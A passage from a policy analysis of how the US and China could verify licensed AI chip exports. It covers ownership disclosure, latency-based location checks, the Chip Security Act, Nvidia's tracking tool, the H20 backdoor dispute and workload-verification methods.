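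Under the rule, a data-centre manager in Malaysia therefore has the same problem that BIS had with New Matrix, but without BIS's intelligence or its channel to MOFCOM. BIS may also be reluctant to enforce the rule. Unusually, it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this to mean that the Commerce Department had resisted publishing the rule.

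### Disclosure terms for identifying buyers and users

MOFCOM could attach an official record of the buyer's beneficial owners to each end-user statement, and report any change for as long as the buyer keeps the chips. BIS would see who owns licensed buyers without gaining access to the rest of China's ownership records. Beijing would want a promise that BIS would use the names only for chip licences. BIS could still compare the names with its own intelligence without telling MOFCOM what it found.

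Reciprocity would be awkward for Washington. MOFCOM asks who the American users of Chinese rare earths are, and it might also want to know who owns those users. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government, so Washington would probably have to collect ownership information from each buyer.

The buyer should have to notify BIS and MOFCOM before a chip changes owner, operator or building, and give the chip's serial number. It should also have to notify them before its own ownership changes. Otherwise a blacklisted firm could obtain chips without notifying either government by buying the company that holds them.

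Chips can go missing after a legal sale. In November 2026, a server rack with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips turned up in Shanghai. Its maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia under licence in late 2025 as a sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it reached China is still unconfirmed. A duty to report each transfer wouldn't stop a smuggler, but investigators would know who last reported having the rack.

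A minimum size would make the list of cloud customers much shorter. If providers had to name only customers using at least 500 chips at once, a provider with 75,000 chips could have no more than 150 such customers at any moment. Providers would have to add up the chips used by accounts with the same owner or payer, so that a customer couldn't avoid being named by splitting its work among ten accounts of 50 chips each.

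For smaller accounts, the provider could check its customers against the public Entity List without disclosing their names. To confirm these checks, BIS could pick account numbers at random and read their identity records at the provider's office, with a MOFCOM official present. Beijing would have to approve this access in advance under the Data Security Law. If Beijing considered a customer's identity a state secret, the provider could move that customer to Chinese-made chips, which the American licence doesn't cover.

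## Checking where the chips are

Requiring owners to report transfers relies on their honesty. Location verification remotely checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is, and the most promising method measures how long the chip takes to respond to a signal. Location verification could help detect chips moved from Malaysia to China, but it is much less useful for chips that are in China legally.

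### How a ping limits the distance

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank that published Avellar's report, recommends a method based on signal delay. In outline it works like this:

1. A server at a known place, known as a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip answered. The number is new each time, so nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
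4. The landmark measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v·t/2

Here d is the distance, v is the signal's speed and t is the round-trip time, which is halved because the signal goes out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 km. Radio links can approach 300 km per millisecond, so a limit that holds for any kind of link would be 1,500 km.

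The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables bend, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre limit. Using several landmarks narrows down the location, since the chip must be within all of their limits.

An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near, while a slow one shows very little. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply in 5 milliseconds. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip must be within 750 km, and Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 1,900 km away. If someone moves the chip to Shenzhen, a reply over fibre will take at least 25 milliseconds. That delay is suspicious, though a bad connection in Malaysia could also cause it. A fast reply to a landmark in Hong Kong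 would show that the chip had left Malaysia.

IAPS compared this method with two more familiar ones:

| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | 3 to 100 metres | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal |
| Nearby phone masts and wifi routers | 50 to 500 metres | Relies on insecure public networks, and usually needs an added antenna |
| Signal delay | 10 to 1,000 km | Imprecise, and needs a network of secure landmarks |

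### How the check can fail

If someone copies a chip's secret key, another computer can answer in its place from the approved site. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be at a permitted location. IAPS thinks the method would still deter most smugglers, but not necessarily a state.

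An offline chip can't respond to a location check. Military computing sites often have no outside connection, and chips in a warehouse have none. BIS could treat a missing response as a reason to investigate, but chips also stop responding when they break. At the replacement rate in the American study that Avellar cites, a company with 75,000 chips would replace about 340 a year.

Some systems rely on the owner or its software to report a chip's location, and those reports can be false. A signature identifies the chip that sent the report but doesn't prove that the reported location is correct. A landmark's measurement is harder to fake, provided that nobody has tampered with the landmark.

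### What it can show inside China

American officials fear that some chips will end up in China, but the H200s that BIS licenses for China are already there. BIS therefore needs to know which building the H200s are in, and signal delay usually can't establish that.

If the licensed data centre in Hangzhou were 5 km from an unlicensed one belonging to a military institute, moving a chip from one to the other would change the round-trip time by at most about 0.05 milliseconds, which ordinary variations in network traffic could hide. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, enough to include many of a large city's data centres.

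The same problem affects the chips waiting in Hong Kong. Central Hong Kong is only about 30 km from central Shenzhen, so even a very accurate system might not detect a chip crossing to the mainland.

Even this accuracy would require landmarks close to the chips, and so on Chinese territory. A landmark in Taipei would be about 600 km from a chip in Hangzhou, so a reply over fibre would take at least 6 milliseconds and could at best place the chip within 600 km of Taipei. Real traffic would take longer because it has to pass through China's international network gateways.

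Location checks could still detect a move between distant cities. IAPS notes that a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time may mean someone has moved it, though a network change could have the same effect. If landmarks in Hangzhou stopped getting fast replies from 500 chips and landmarks in Beijing began getting them, BIS would have good grounds to ask for a visit.

The signed reply can also help during a site visit. A dummy server with a copied serial-number sticker, like the replicas in the Supermicro case, has no valid key. After the operator unplugged every outside connection, an American officer could connect a portable landmark to the hall's internal network, so any valid signature would have to come from inside the hall. This would confirm the identity of thousands of chips without anyone opening a server, and the officer would learn nothing about what the chips were computing.

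### The Georgetown study

The most thorough comparison of methods is the September 2026 study by CSET. It covers five ways to check a chip's location:

- an inspector visits the site;
- the owner mails the chip to an inspector;
- the owner shows the chip on video;
- the owner keeps an electronic inventory;
- the chip's location comes from satellites, nearby networks or timed pings.

The researchers judged each method by whether an outsider can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well it resists cheating and whether inspectors can repeat it. In an interview with Tavenner, Jacob Feldgoise, who worked on the study, said only site visits and pings currently meet all four criteria. Avellar views mail-in inspections more favourably than Feldgoise does.

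The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips pings and site visits would detect per dollar. Pings detected at least as many as site visits in every scenario. This strongly supports using pings to search large numbers of chips, because the result doesn't depend on a single guess about how much smuggling there is. But a ping can only produce a lead, which someone has to investigate. In China, an American officer would have to do that on a visit arranged by MOFCOM, so the advantage of pings is probably smaller there than in Malaysia.

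The study calls the cost of a ping system "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At that price, $1 million would pay for 13 landmarks for three years, which might be enough to show that a chip isn't in China but not to locate it precisely. The highest estimate is about $14 a year for each of the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China, but that excludes software for the chips and staff to follow up on alerts.

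CSET concludes that a ping system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its serious shortcomings have had too little attention. One is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, as the Megaspeed rentals showed. Feldgoise also said nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

The CSET study recommends letting companies choose among the methods that meet the criteria. After a trial period, BIS would decide whether to require particular ones. The study also recommends that a single organisation keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and report any chip that is elsewhere. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks, because a chip designer or owner would have a conflict of interest. That would work in a country that trusts BIS's choice, but in China the operator would also need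 Beijing's approval.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a chip-tracking bill, in May 2025. It covers high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and the H200 belongs to one of them. The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version of the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable and using techniques feasible when the bill becomes law. The department can choose among several kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits, company statements and pings, so the bill may not lead to a ping system.

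Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits only have to be "periodic". Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the concern is sound, since a company that can predict an audit can return missing chips before it takes place.

The committee's wording also fits licensed sales to China poorly. The standard is whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, and a licensed H200 in Hangzhou is already in one. A mechanism could meet that standard without detecting that the chip had moved across the city.

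Industry groups doubt that the bill is practical. In July 2025 several of them, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review first. In March 2026 the association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

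The technical evidence mostly supports Foster. Critics of the original deadline said major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. But James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key, and researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. IAPS thought a rollout could take as little as six months.

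Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* also objects that location doesn't show who is using a chip. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone, but a chip that has left its approved country is still worth investigating.

The trade groups' warning that foreign buyers will distrust American chips is harder to assess because no one has measured how many would switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. But China's reaction to the H20 shows that the concern is real.

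The bill is close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that House and Senate negotiators released the text of the defence bill late on December 8 with all three included. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defence bill on December 9, before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

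### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia has itself begun to require some tracking. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor the condition and performance of their chips across data centres. It also uses server data and signal delay to check whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

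Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that Nvidia first told cloud companies in the region to join its monitoring programme if they wanted to be official partners. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. These companies could then verify their chips' identity and location when BIS audits them. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

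The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee. In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. At the hearing he acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had reached China despite the restrictions, according to Techkoll.

Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS will get location data outside audits.

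The tool is poorly suited to the chips that China may buy, such as the H200. It relies on signed reports that, according to Voltgrid News, work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, and the H200 is older than both. The H100 demonstration suggests that pings could work on the H200, since the two chips share a design, but Nvidia would have to support the feature.

### The H20 dispute

Beijing's distrust of tracking became public in the summer of 2025. In mid-July, Nvidia said Washington had promised to let it sell the H20 in China again. Later that month, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification on advanced chips to make sure they were not in countries of concern.

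On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways to get into or control a device) in the H20 and provide supporting documents. In its notice, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The notice included no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

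Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The next day a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said the company had to offer convincing proof of security to regain Chinese users' trust. On August 5 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post that also rejected proposals to add such functions. He argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers, and that it differed from the feature for finding or wiping a lost phone because the phone's owner controls that feature.

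A social media account affiliated with Chinese state television then called the H20 unsafe and said a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. On August 12, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

The next day, Reuters revealed that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought might be diverted to China (Reason, *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025). Investigators had added the devices to particular shipments, so the devices were not evidence of a function built into the H20, but they did show that the US government was willing to track hardware without telling the buyer.

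Later in August, Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on the H20. It sold only about $50 million worth of the chip in the quarter that ended in October, and said large orders had not come in because of geopolitics and Chinese competition.

It is hard to say how much of this was about security. In September, the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large Chinese companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, which suggests Beijing also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. Beijing later allowed some imports of the H200, which has the same basic design as the H20. If it had been certain that the H20 had a dangerous backdoor, it would probably have kept the H200 out too. Either Nvidia's answers reassured Chinese officials, or the officials decided that commercial companies could accept the risk.

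### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

Reporting a location and disabling a chip are separate functions. A chip only has to sign a number to answer a ping, whereas remote shutdown requires it to respond to an outside command, or to stop working unless it regularly receives permission to continue. Transformer notes that neither the ping method nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch.

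Some American researchers propose combining location checks with limits on how chips work. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working or slows its links to other chips if nobody can verify its location. Printer makers use a similar system to stop people using cartridges from another region. IAPS treats region locking as an optional later step, but a Chinese official who reads the paper could reasonably ask whether accepting location checks makes it more likely.

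The location check and the shutdown function may also share parts. Nvidia writes and signs the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, so it could in principle issue an update that adds a shutdown function to a chip that previously only answered pings. A promise about the current firmware wouldn't cover later updates.

### What evidence could satisfy Beijing

China could get good evidence that a location check does only what the US says it does, and some of that evidence would not depend on trusting Nvidia. But nobody can prove that a chip with about 80 billion transistors has no hidden function.

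Chinese engineers could begin by reading the source code for the location check and the firmware around it. They would also need to compile the code themselves and confirm that the result matched the program on the chips. Britain had trouble with this second step when it reviewed Huawei's telecoms equipment. From 2010 a centre in Banbury examined the equipment under British government oversight. Its overseers later reported that they could give only limited assurance, partly because they couldn't confirm that the code they had reviewed was the code running in British networks.

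The Chinese operator could also route all messages to and from the chips through a Chinese-made gateway that allowed only the random number in and the signature out. A shutdown command from abroad could then get through only if someone hid it in the random number, and the operator could reduce that risk by having a Chinese computer help generate the number.

The gateway would also limit how much data could leak out. A typical signature is 96 bytes, so if 75,000 chips each sent one a day and every byte carried stolen data, they could leak about 7 megabytes a day. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte AI model would take about 380 years. A much smaller secret, such as a password, could still leak.

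Engineers could test whether the chips need permission to keep working by disconnecting a random sample for several months and checking whether any slow down or stop. The operator should also be able to refuse a firmware update without breaking its licence, at least until Chinese engineers have examined the update.

Washington could also commit in writing not to require a disabling function in chips licensed for China. Congress could later override that commitment, so the gateway and the right to refuse updates would matter more to Beijing.

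### Disclosure terms for location checks

The landmarks are the hardest part to arrange. Washington would have to trust the clocks and reports of a Chinese operator, while Beijing would have to let an American operator run measuring equipment near Chinese data centres. Washington could keep landmarks secure at its embassy and consulates in China, but Beijing would probably object to commercial data centres answering signals from those sites. A third party that both governments certify would be easier to accept. It could keep each landmark in a sealed cabinet at a Chinese telecoms site, with an alarm that alerts both governments if anyone opens it.

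The operator of the landmarks would need each chip's serial number, public key, approved city and reply times. BIS and MOFCOM would need much less. For each chip, both could receive the same result at the same time: consistent with the approved city, inconsistent with it, or no reply. If a chip failed the check, they would also get its serial number and the date of its last good reply. MOFCOM would then have a fixed time to arrange a visit.

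Even these results would reveal how many licensed chips were running and when a large group went offline. Checking each chip at a random time once a week, instead of continuously, would hide most of that pattern. A location accurate only to 32 km would also be of little use to someone planning an air strike. Fleet Intelligence would be a bad basis for the system unless Nvidia removed its performance monitoring, which could give clues about what the chips were doing. Beijing would also have to approve the weekly results in advance under the Data Security Law.

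Inspecting the software would create a risk for Washington, because Chinese engineers who found a flaw in Nvidia's firmware might be able to use it against the same chips in American data centres. Since 2021, China has required technology suppliers to report security flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days. Nvidia could limit the danger by showing the code in a secure room that reviewers can't take copies from, and by keeping the location check separate from the rest of the firmware so that reviewers need to read less code. The agreement should also require reviewers to tell Nvidia about any flaw before they tell anyone else, and China would have to exempt them from any domestic rule that conflicts with this.

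## Checking what the chips are used for

A location check can't show what a chip is computing. BIS currently judges this mainly from what the buyer declares and whether that fits what BIS knows about the buyer.

### Comparing the declared use with the business

A licence application states how the buyer intends to use the chips, and BIS can compare this with the buyer's products, staff and revenue. A furniture maker that wants 1,000 H200s, for example, would need to explain why.

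Simple arithmetic can help check whether a company's stated use fits the number of chips it bought. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes that a chip serving users produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 1,000 chips could produce about 345 million answers a day, each 500 tokens long. If the Hangzhou company says its chips are for a chatbot with 100,000 daily users, it has either bought far too many or plans to use them for something else.

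A mismatch between a company's chips and their declared uses can be innocent, because companies buy chips for busy hours and future growth. A match is even weaker evidence, because the declared uses will nearly always look plausible. Tencent and Alibaba, for example, could probably find civilian work for every chip BIS has approved for them. The comparison also doesn't show what the chips are computing, and a site visit adds little, since the company wrote any job log the officer sees.

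### Checking a job without seeing it

Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check computations without showing them to the inspector. The working draft is written for an agreement between rival states, but the method would be the same for licensed H200s.

The method depends on hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a different one, and it is impractical to work out the file from the hash. A company can therefore hand over a hash today and prove later that it hasn't altered the file.

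Suppose the Hangzhou company declares that its 1,000 H200s only run a chatbot. The check would go roughly like this:

1. Technicians from both sides inspect the hall and confirm that every cable to the outside world passes through a recording device. Both sides see the cabling.
2. The device computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves, and sends only the hashes to BIS. An optical splitter gives the company an identical copy of what BIS receives. BIS can't tell from a hash whether the data were a recipe or a radar image.
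3. The company stores the data and keeps a record of which hashes belong to which job, along with the model, software and settings it used. BIS sees none of the data.
4. Later, BIS picks some hashes at random and sends them to an audit room over a one-way link. The company now learns which jobs BIS will check, but it is too late to change them.
5. The company loads the data and model for those jobs into the audit room's computers, which are cut off from outside networks. The computers confirm that the data match the hashes, then rerun the jobs.
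6. The room reports whether each rerun matched the original. Both sides see the same report, and BIS sees nothing else.

If the company's engineers train a model for a military institute at night, they have to get the finished model out of the hall. If they send it through the recorded cable and BIS picks that piece of traffic, the company will have no chatbot conversation that reproduces it.

Checking a declared training run is similar, except that rerunning all of it would cost too much. The company saves the state of the model at intervals, and the audit room reruns a few of the steps in between. *OVIG* (2026) describes a version of this that compares the changes each step makes to the model.

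Neither side has to trust the other's processors. BIS relies on its own recording device. The company doesn't trust that device, so it checks the device's hashes against its own and re-sends them on a fixed schedule, which stops the device from passing information to BIS through the timing of the hashes. Each side also has its own computers in the audit room, and both sides' computers must produce the same result.

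Both sides have to trust the splitters and one-way links, but these contain no processors, and either side can take samples apart. They also have to trust the guards and cameras. BIS must be confident that data can't leave the hall by another route, such as a hidden radio or a signal sent through the power line.

A rerun can give slightly different results from the original because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which can change the rounding. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar check for customers of AI companies and accepts differences within a set tolerance. This prevents some false alarms but also lets a cheat make small changes undetected. The alternative is to make every computation exactly repeatable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for this in 2026 and reports that it slows the chips very little, so Chinese companies may not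 find the requirement hard to meet.

### What the recording can miss

The recording device can't detect a job whose results stay inside the hall, and it can miss small results. The largest version of Segment Anything, a model Meta released in 2023 to outline objects in images, is about 2.5 gigabytes. On the assumptions in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 1,000 chips running a chatbot would send out about 35 terabytes a day. A model the size of Segment Anything, disguised as ordinary answers, would make up about 0.007% of that. Inspectors would have to rerun about 41,000 random samples of the day's traffic for a 95% chance of finding any of it.

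A more patient cheat could hide the model in the wording of genuine answers. The same paper estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could still go undetected in a good rerun. At that rate, the 1,000 chips could leak the model in about 28 hours. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

The scheme therefore protects much better against the secret training of very large models, which is mainly what it was designed for. A trillion-parameter model, about 400 times the size of Segment Anything, would take over a year to leak from the same hall.

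### Six ways to check, and a neutral data centre

Recording traffic is one of six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe in their 2025 report. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that together the six would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

| Approach | How it would work | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis | Gives the most detailed view | Needs trusted suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
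| Network recording devices | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Physical sensors | Power meters estimate the total work done, and secure computers rerun samples | Can be added to existing chips | Has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Nearly ready to use | Fails if the few people who know stay loyal |
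| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Simple, with precedents | Fails if employees lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | May not need the other side's consent | Hard for anyone else to verify |

The approaches that rely on people could start soonest, but they are poorly suited to licensed sales to China. An engineer in Hangzhou who told BIS about a hidden military computing job could be prosecuted for espionage. Routine checks on licensed chips would therefore have to rely mainly on the technical approaches.

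In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues propose doing the reruns in a neutral data centre instead of an audit room at the company's site. The two governments would build, maintain and guard it together, and neither could read the data inside. The hashes could come from recording devices, as in Cankaya's scheme, or from "confidential computing", a security feature that lets a chip prove what code it is running while keeping the data hidden.

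The H200 already has this feature, which would make it quick to introduce. But Beijing distrusts checks built into Nvidia's hardware, and BIS would need the feature to resist tampering by a state that physically possesses the chip.

Published estimates of time and cost are rough. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce recording devices in as little as several months, but that new security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of all AI chips. They estimate that a complete system would take a few years, and say the difficulty and cost of installing recording devices at scale are unknown. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* assesses which measures could be secure with one year's notice. It rates limits on network connection speeds as feasible, reruns as probably feasible, and reliably wiping a server rack's memory, which would help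 expose hidden jobs, as doubtful.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration recording device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's draft aims for a full system to cost less than 10% of the price of the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If an H200 costs $30,000, the 75,000 approved for Alibaba would cost $2.25 billion, and 1% of that would be $22.5 million. The target is only a goal, since nobody has built such a system at that scale.

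Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data, could eventually replace the audit room. Cankaya's draft uses a published measurement in which one chip took about 803 seconds to prove a single answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. That is extremely slow, but inspectors need to check only a sample of answers. If 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 worked on proofs, they could show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of a day's answers broke the rules. Proofs for training are further off. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent policy studies consider them promising but impractical for the largest models.

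### What the 2026 pilots have shown

The best measurements so far come from a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of an H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Some of the time the chip was idle or answering queries, as declared. At other times it was secretly training a model, and in some recordings Kimpson disguised the training, for example by alternating it with answering queries.

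The detection software learned only what declared work looked like and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden between queries, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results are impressive for a sensor that never reads the company's data. Earlier studies trained software on examples of permitted and forbidden work, and it could fail when work was disguised in ways those examples didn't include. In one study, detection fell to 43% against a disguised form of fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further).

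But Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and the study didn't test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. One false alarm is also too few to estimate a rate. If the rate held, a site with 1,000 chips would have about 2,700 false alarms a day.

The weakest point is the recording that defines normal activity for the software, which sets its alarm threshold from about 28 minutes of declared work. Kimpson showed that an operator could sabotage this recording by adding 90 seconds of training to it. The software then missed all the training in one of the disguised runs, and it raised no extra alarms that would warn the inspector. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip runs while they make the recording.

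The larger pilots have not published results yet. Amodo, a British engineering firm, describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* a system it is building to record traffic and rerun jobs on a rack of H200s. The recording device in Cankaya's scheme exists only as a design. A simulation of it handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. Specialised hardware would be much faster.

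Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The project will test claims about where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded on them. The institute's own experts will try to defeat the checks without showing Lucid their plans, and will publish what they find even if the checks fail. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%.

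Lucid Computing says nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a progress report in which Amodo rates the security of the computers used for reruns, the installation of recording devices and physical audits as "not on track". So in late 2026, BIS could not buy a working system to put in a Chinese data centre, even if Beijing agreed.

### Why a computation may not show a military purpose

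Even with a perfect verification system, BIS would mainly learn whether a company was training a model or serving users, how large the job was, and whether the company had declared it honestly. The January 2026 licensing policy has a different requirement, that the chips not be for military, military-intelligence or weapons use.

A company in Hefei that makes cameras for factory inspection might use 20 licensed H200s to train a model that finds small, partly hidden objects in moving images. Factories use the model to spot missing screws on a conveyor belt. A drone maker could then buy a copy, train it further on a few thousand pictures of armoured vehicles, and load it onto a drone to pick out targets.

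The Hefei company would pass every check. Its chips are at the right address, its own engineers use them, the current sensor shows training, and the rerun matches the record. The drone maker can do the extra training on a single server with Huawei chips, and the drone uses its own small processor. The licensed chips have therefore produced most of a targeting system without doing any military work.

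If the Hefei company did the extra training itself on the H200s and declared it as factory work, it would clearly break the licence. But the model, software and calculations would be the same as before, and only the pictures and their labels would change. The power use would look the same, and a rerun would match the record because the company did run that job.

The training data would be better evidence. A program in the audit room could search the pictures for tanks and report only whether it found any. This might catch a careless company, but a careful one could label the tanks "type 17", or train on lorries photographed from above and leave the training on tanks to the drone maker. Finding tanks would not prove military use either, because civilian models also learn from pictures of military vehicles, which appear in news photographs and on ordinary roads.

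Cankaya's draft treats checking whether a model is on an approved list as mechanical, but says that deciding whether a model's output is evidence of a forbidden use takes judgement. It suggests that AI agents in the audit room could do some of this work. Washington and Beijing would then have to agree on the agents' instructions and on what to do when an agent reports a violation. The company can't defend itself if the agent reports only "military", but the agent's reasons may reveal the secret that the audit room was meant to protect.

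The best evidence of purpose usually lies outside the data centre, in contracts, payments and the identity of the customer. In the Hefei case, BIS would learn more from the company's sales to the drone maker than from any measurement of its chips. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to have only "limited" verifiability even after five years of serious work.

### Limiting scale or type instead of purpose

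The two governments could limit something that inspectors can measure instead of trying to judge purpose. For example, they could cap the size of training runs or allow only certain types of work, such as serving models from an approved list.

Suppose the licence forbids any training run above 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit calculations, 1,000 H200s would need about 290 days to reach the cap, while 75,000 would need about four. BIS could therefore concentrate on the largest buyers, but it would also have to watch for companies that combine their chips.

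A serving-only rule could rely partly on slow network connections. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers contain very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. At 100 kilobits a second, sending one full update of a trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits per parameter, would take about two and a half years. This approach needs no access to the company's code, and BIS would mainly have to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

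Neither limit would stop the Hefei company. Meta trained Segment Anything on 256 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in 68 hours, using around a thousandth of the computation that a 10²⁵ cap would allow. A thousand H200s could do the same work in under six hours. Sending the finished model out through the slow connection would take a little over two days. Baker and colleagues limit their report to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and warn that verifying a technical limit doesn't show that the limit serves its political aim.

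Washington may lose less than it seems by giving up on checking for small models. A weapons laboratory doesn't need licensed H200s to train an image-recognition model, since a few smuggled, Chinese-made or gaming chips would do. Chip controls could never do much to stop such work. They matter more for very large models, where limits on scale are also easiest to check.

Washington would find the loss harder to accept for large general-purpose models. A language model within the limits could both answer customers' questions and plan military supply routes. If the terms covered only scale and type, they would allow the military use. BIS could also keep its ban on military use, but it would have to tell Congress that the new checks don't enforce it.

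Beijing would no longer have to explain what each job was for, which would protect its military customers and state research projects. In return, it would have to accept limits on civilian companies. ByteDance and Tencent want advanced chips partly to train better models, which a serving-only licence would forbid. A cap that applied only to Chinese companies would be hard to reconcile with Beijing's demand for reciprocity, but extending it to both countries would restrict American developers too, a far larger concession than an inspection clause in a chip licence.

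The distinction between training and serving is also becoming less useful. Developers now train models partly on text written by other models, and training by trial and error involves spending much of the time generating answers. A company could use its H200s only to serve an approved model, then use the answers to train a new model on Huawei chips. It would comply with a serving-only rule even though the H200s had done much of the computation for training. A limit on total output would reduce this, but it would also restrict the company's ordinary business.

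A cap on scale therefore looks more workable than a ban on training, and neither can replace checks on who the customers are.

### Disclosure terms for checking use

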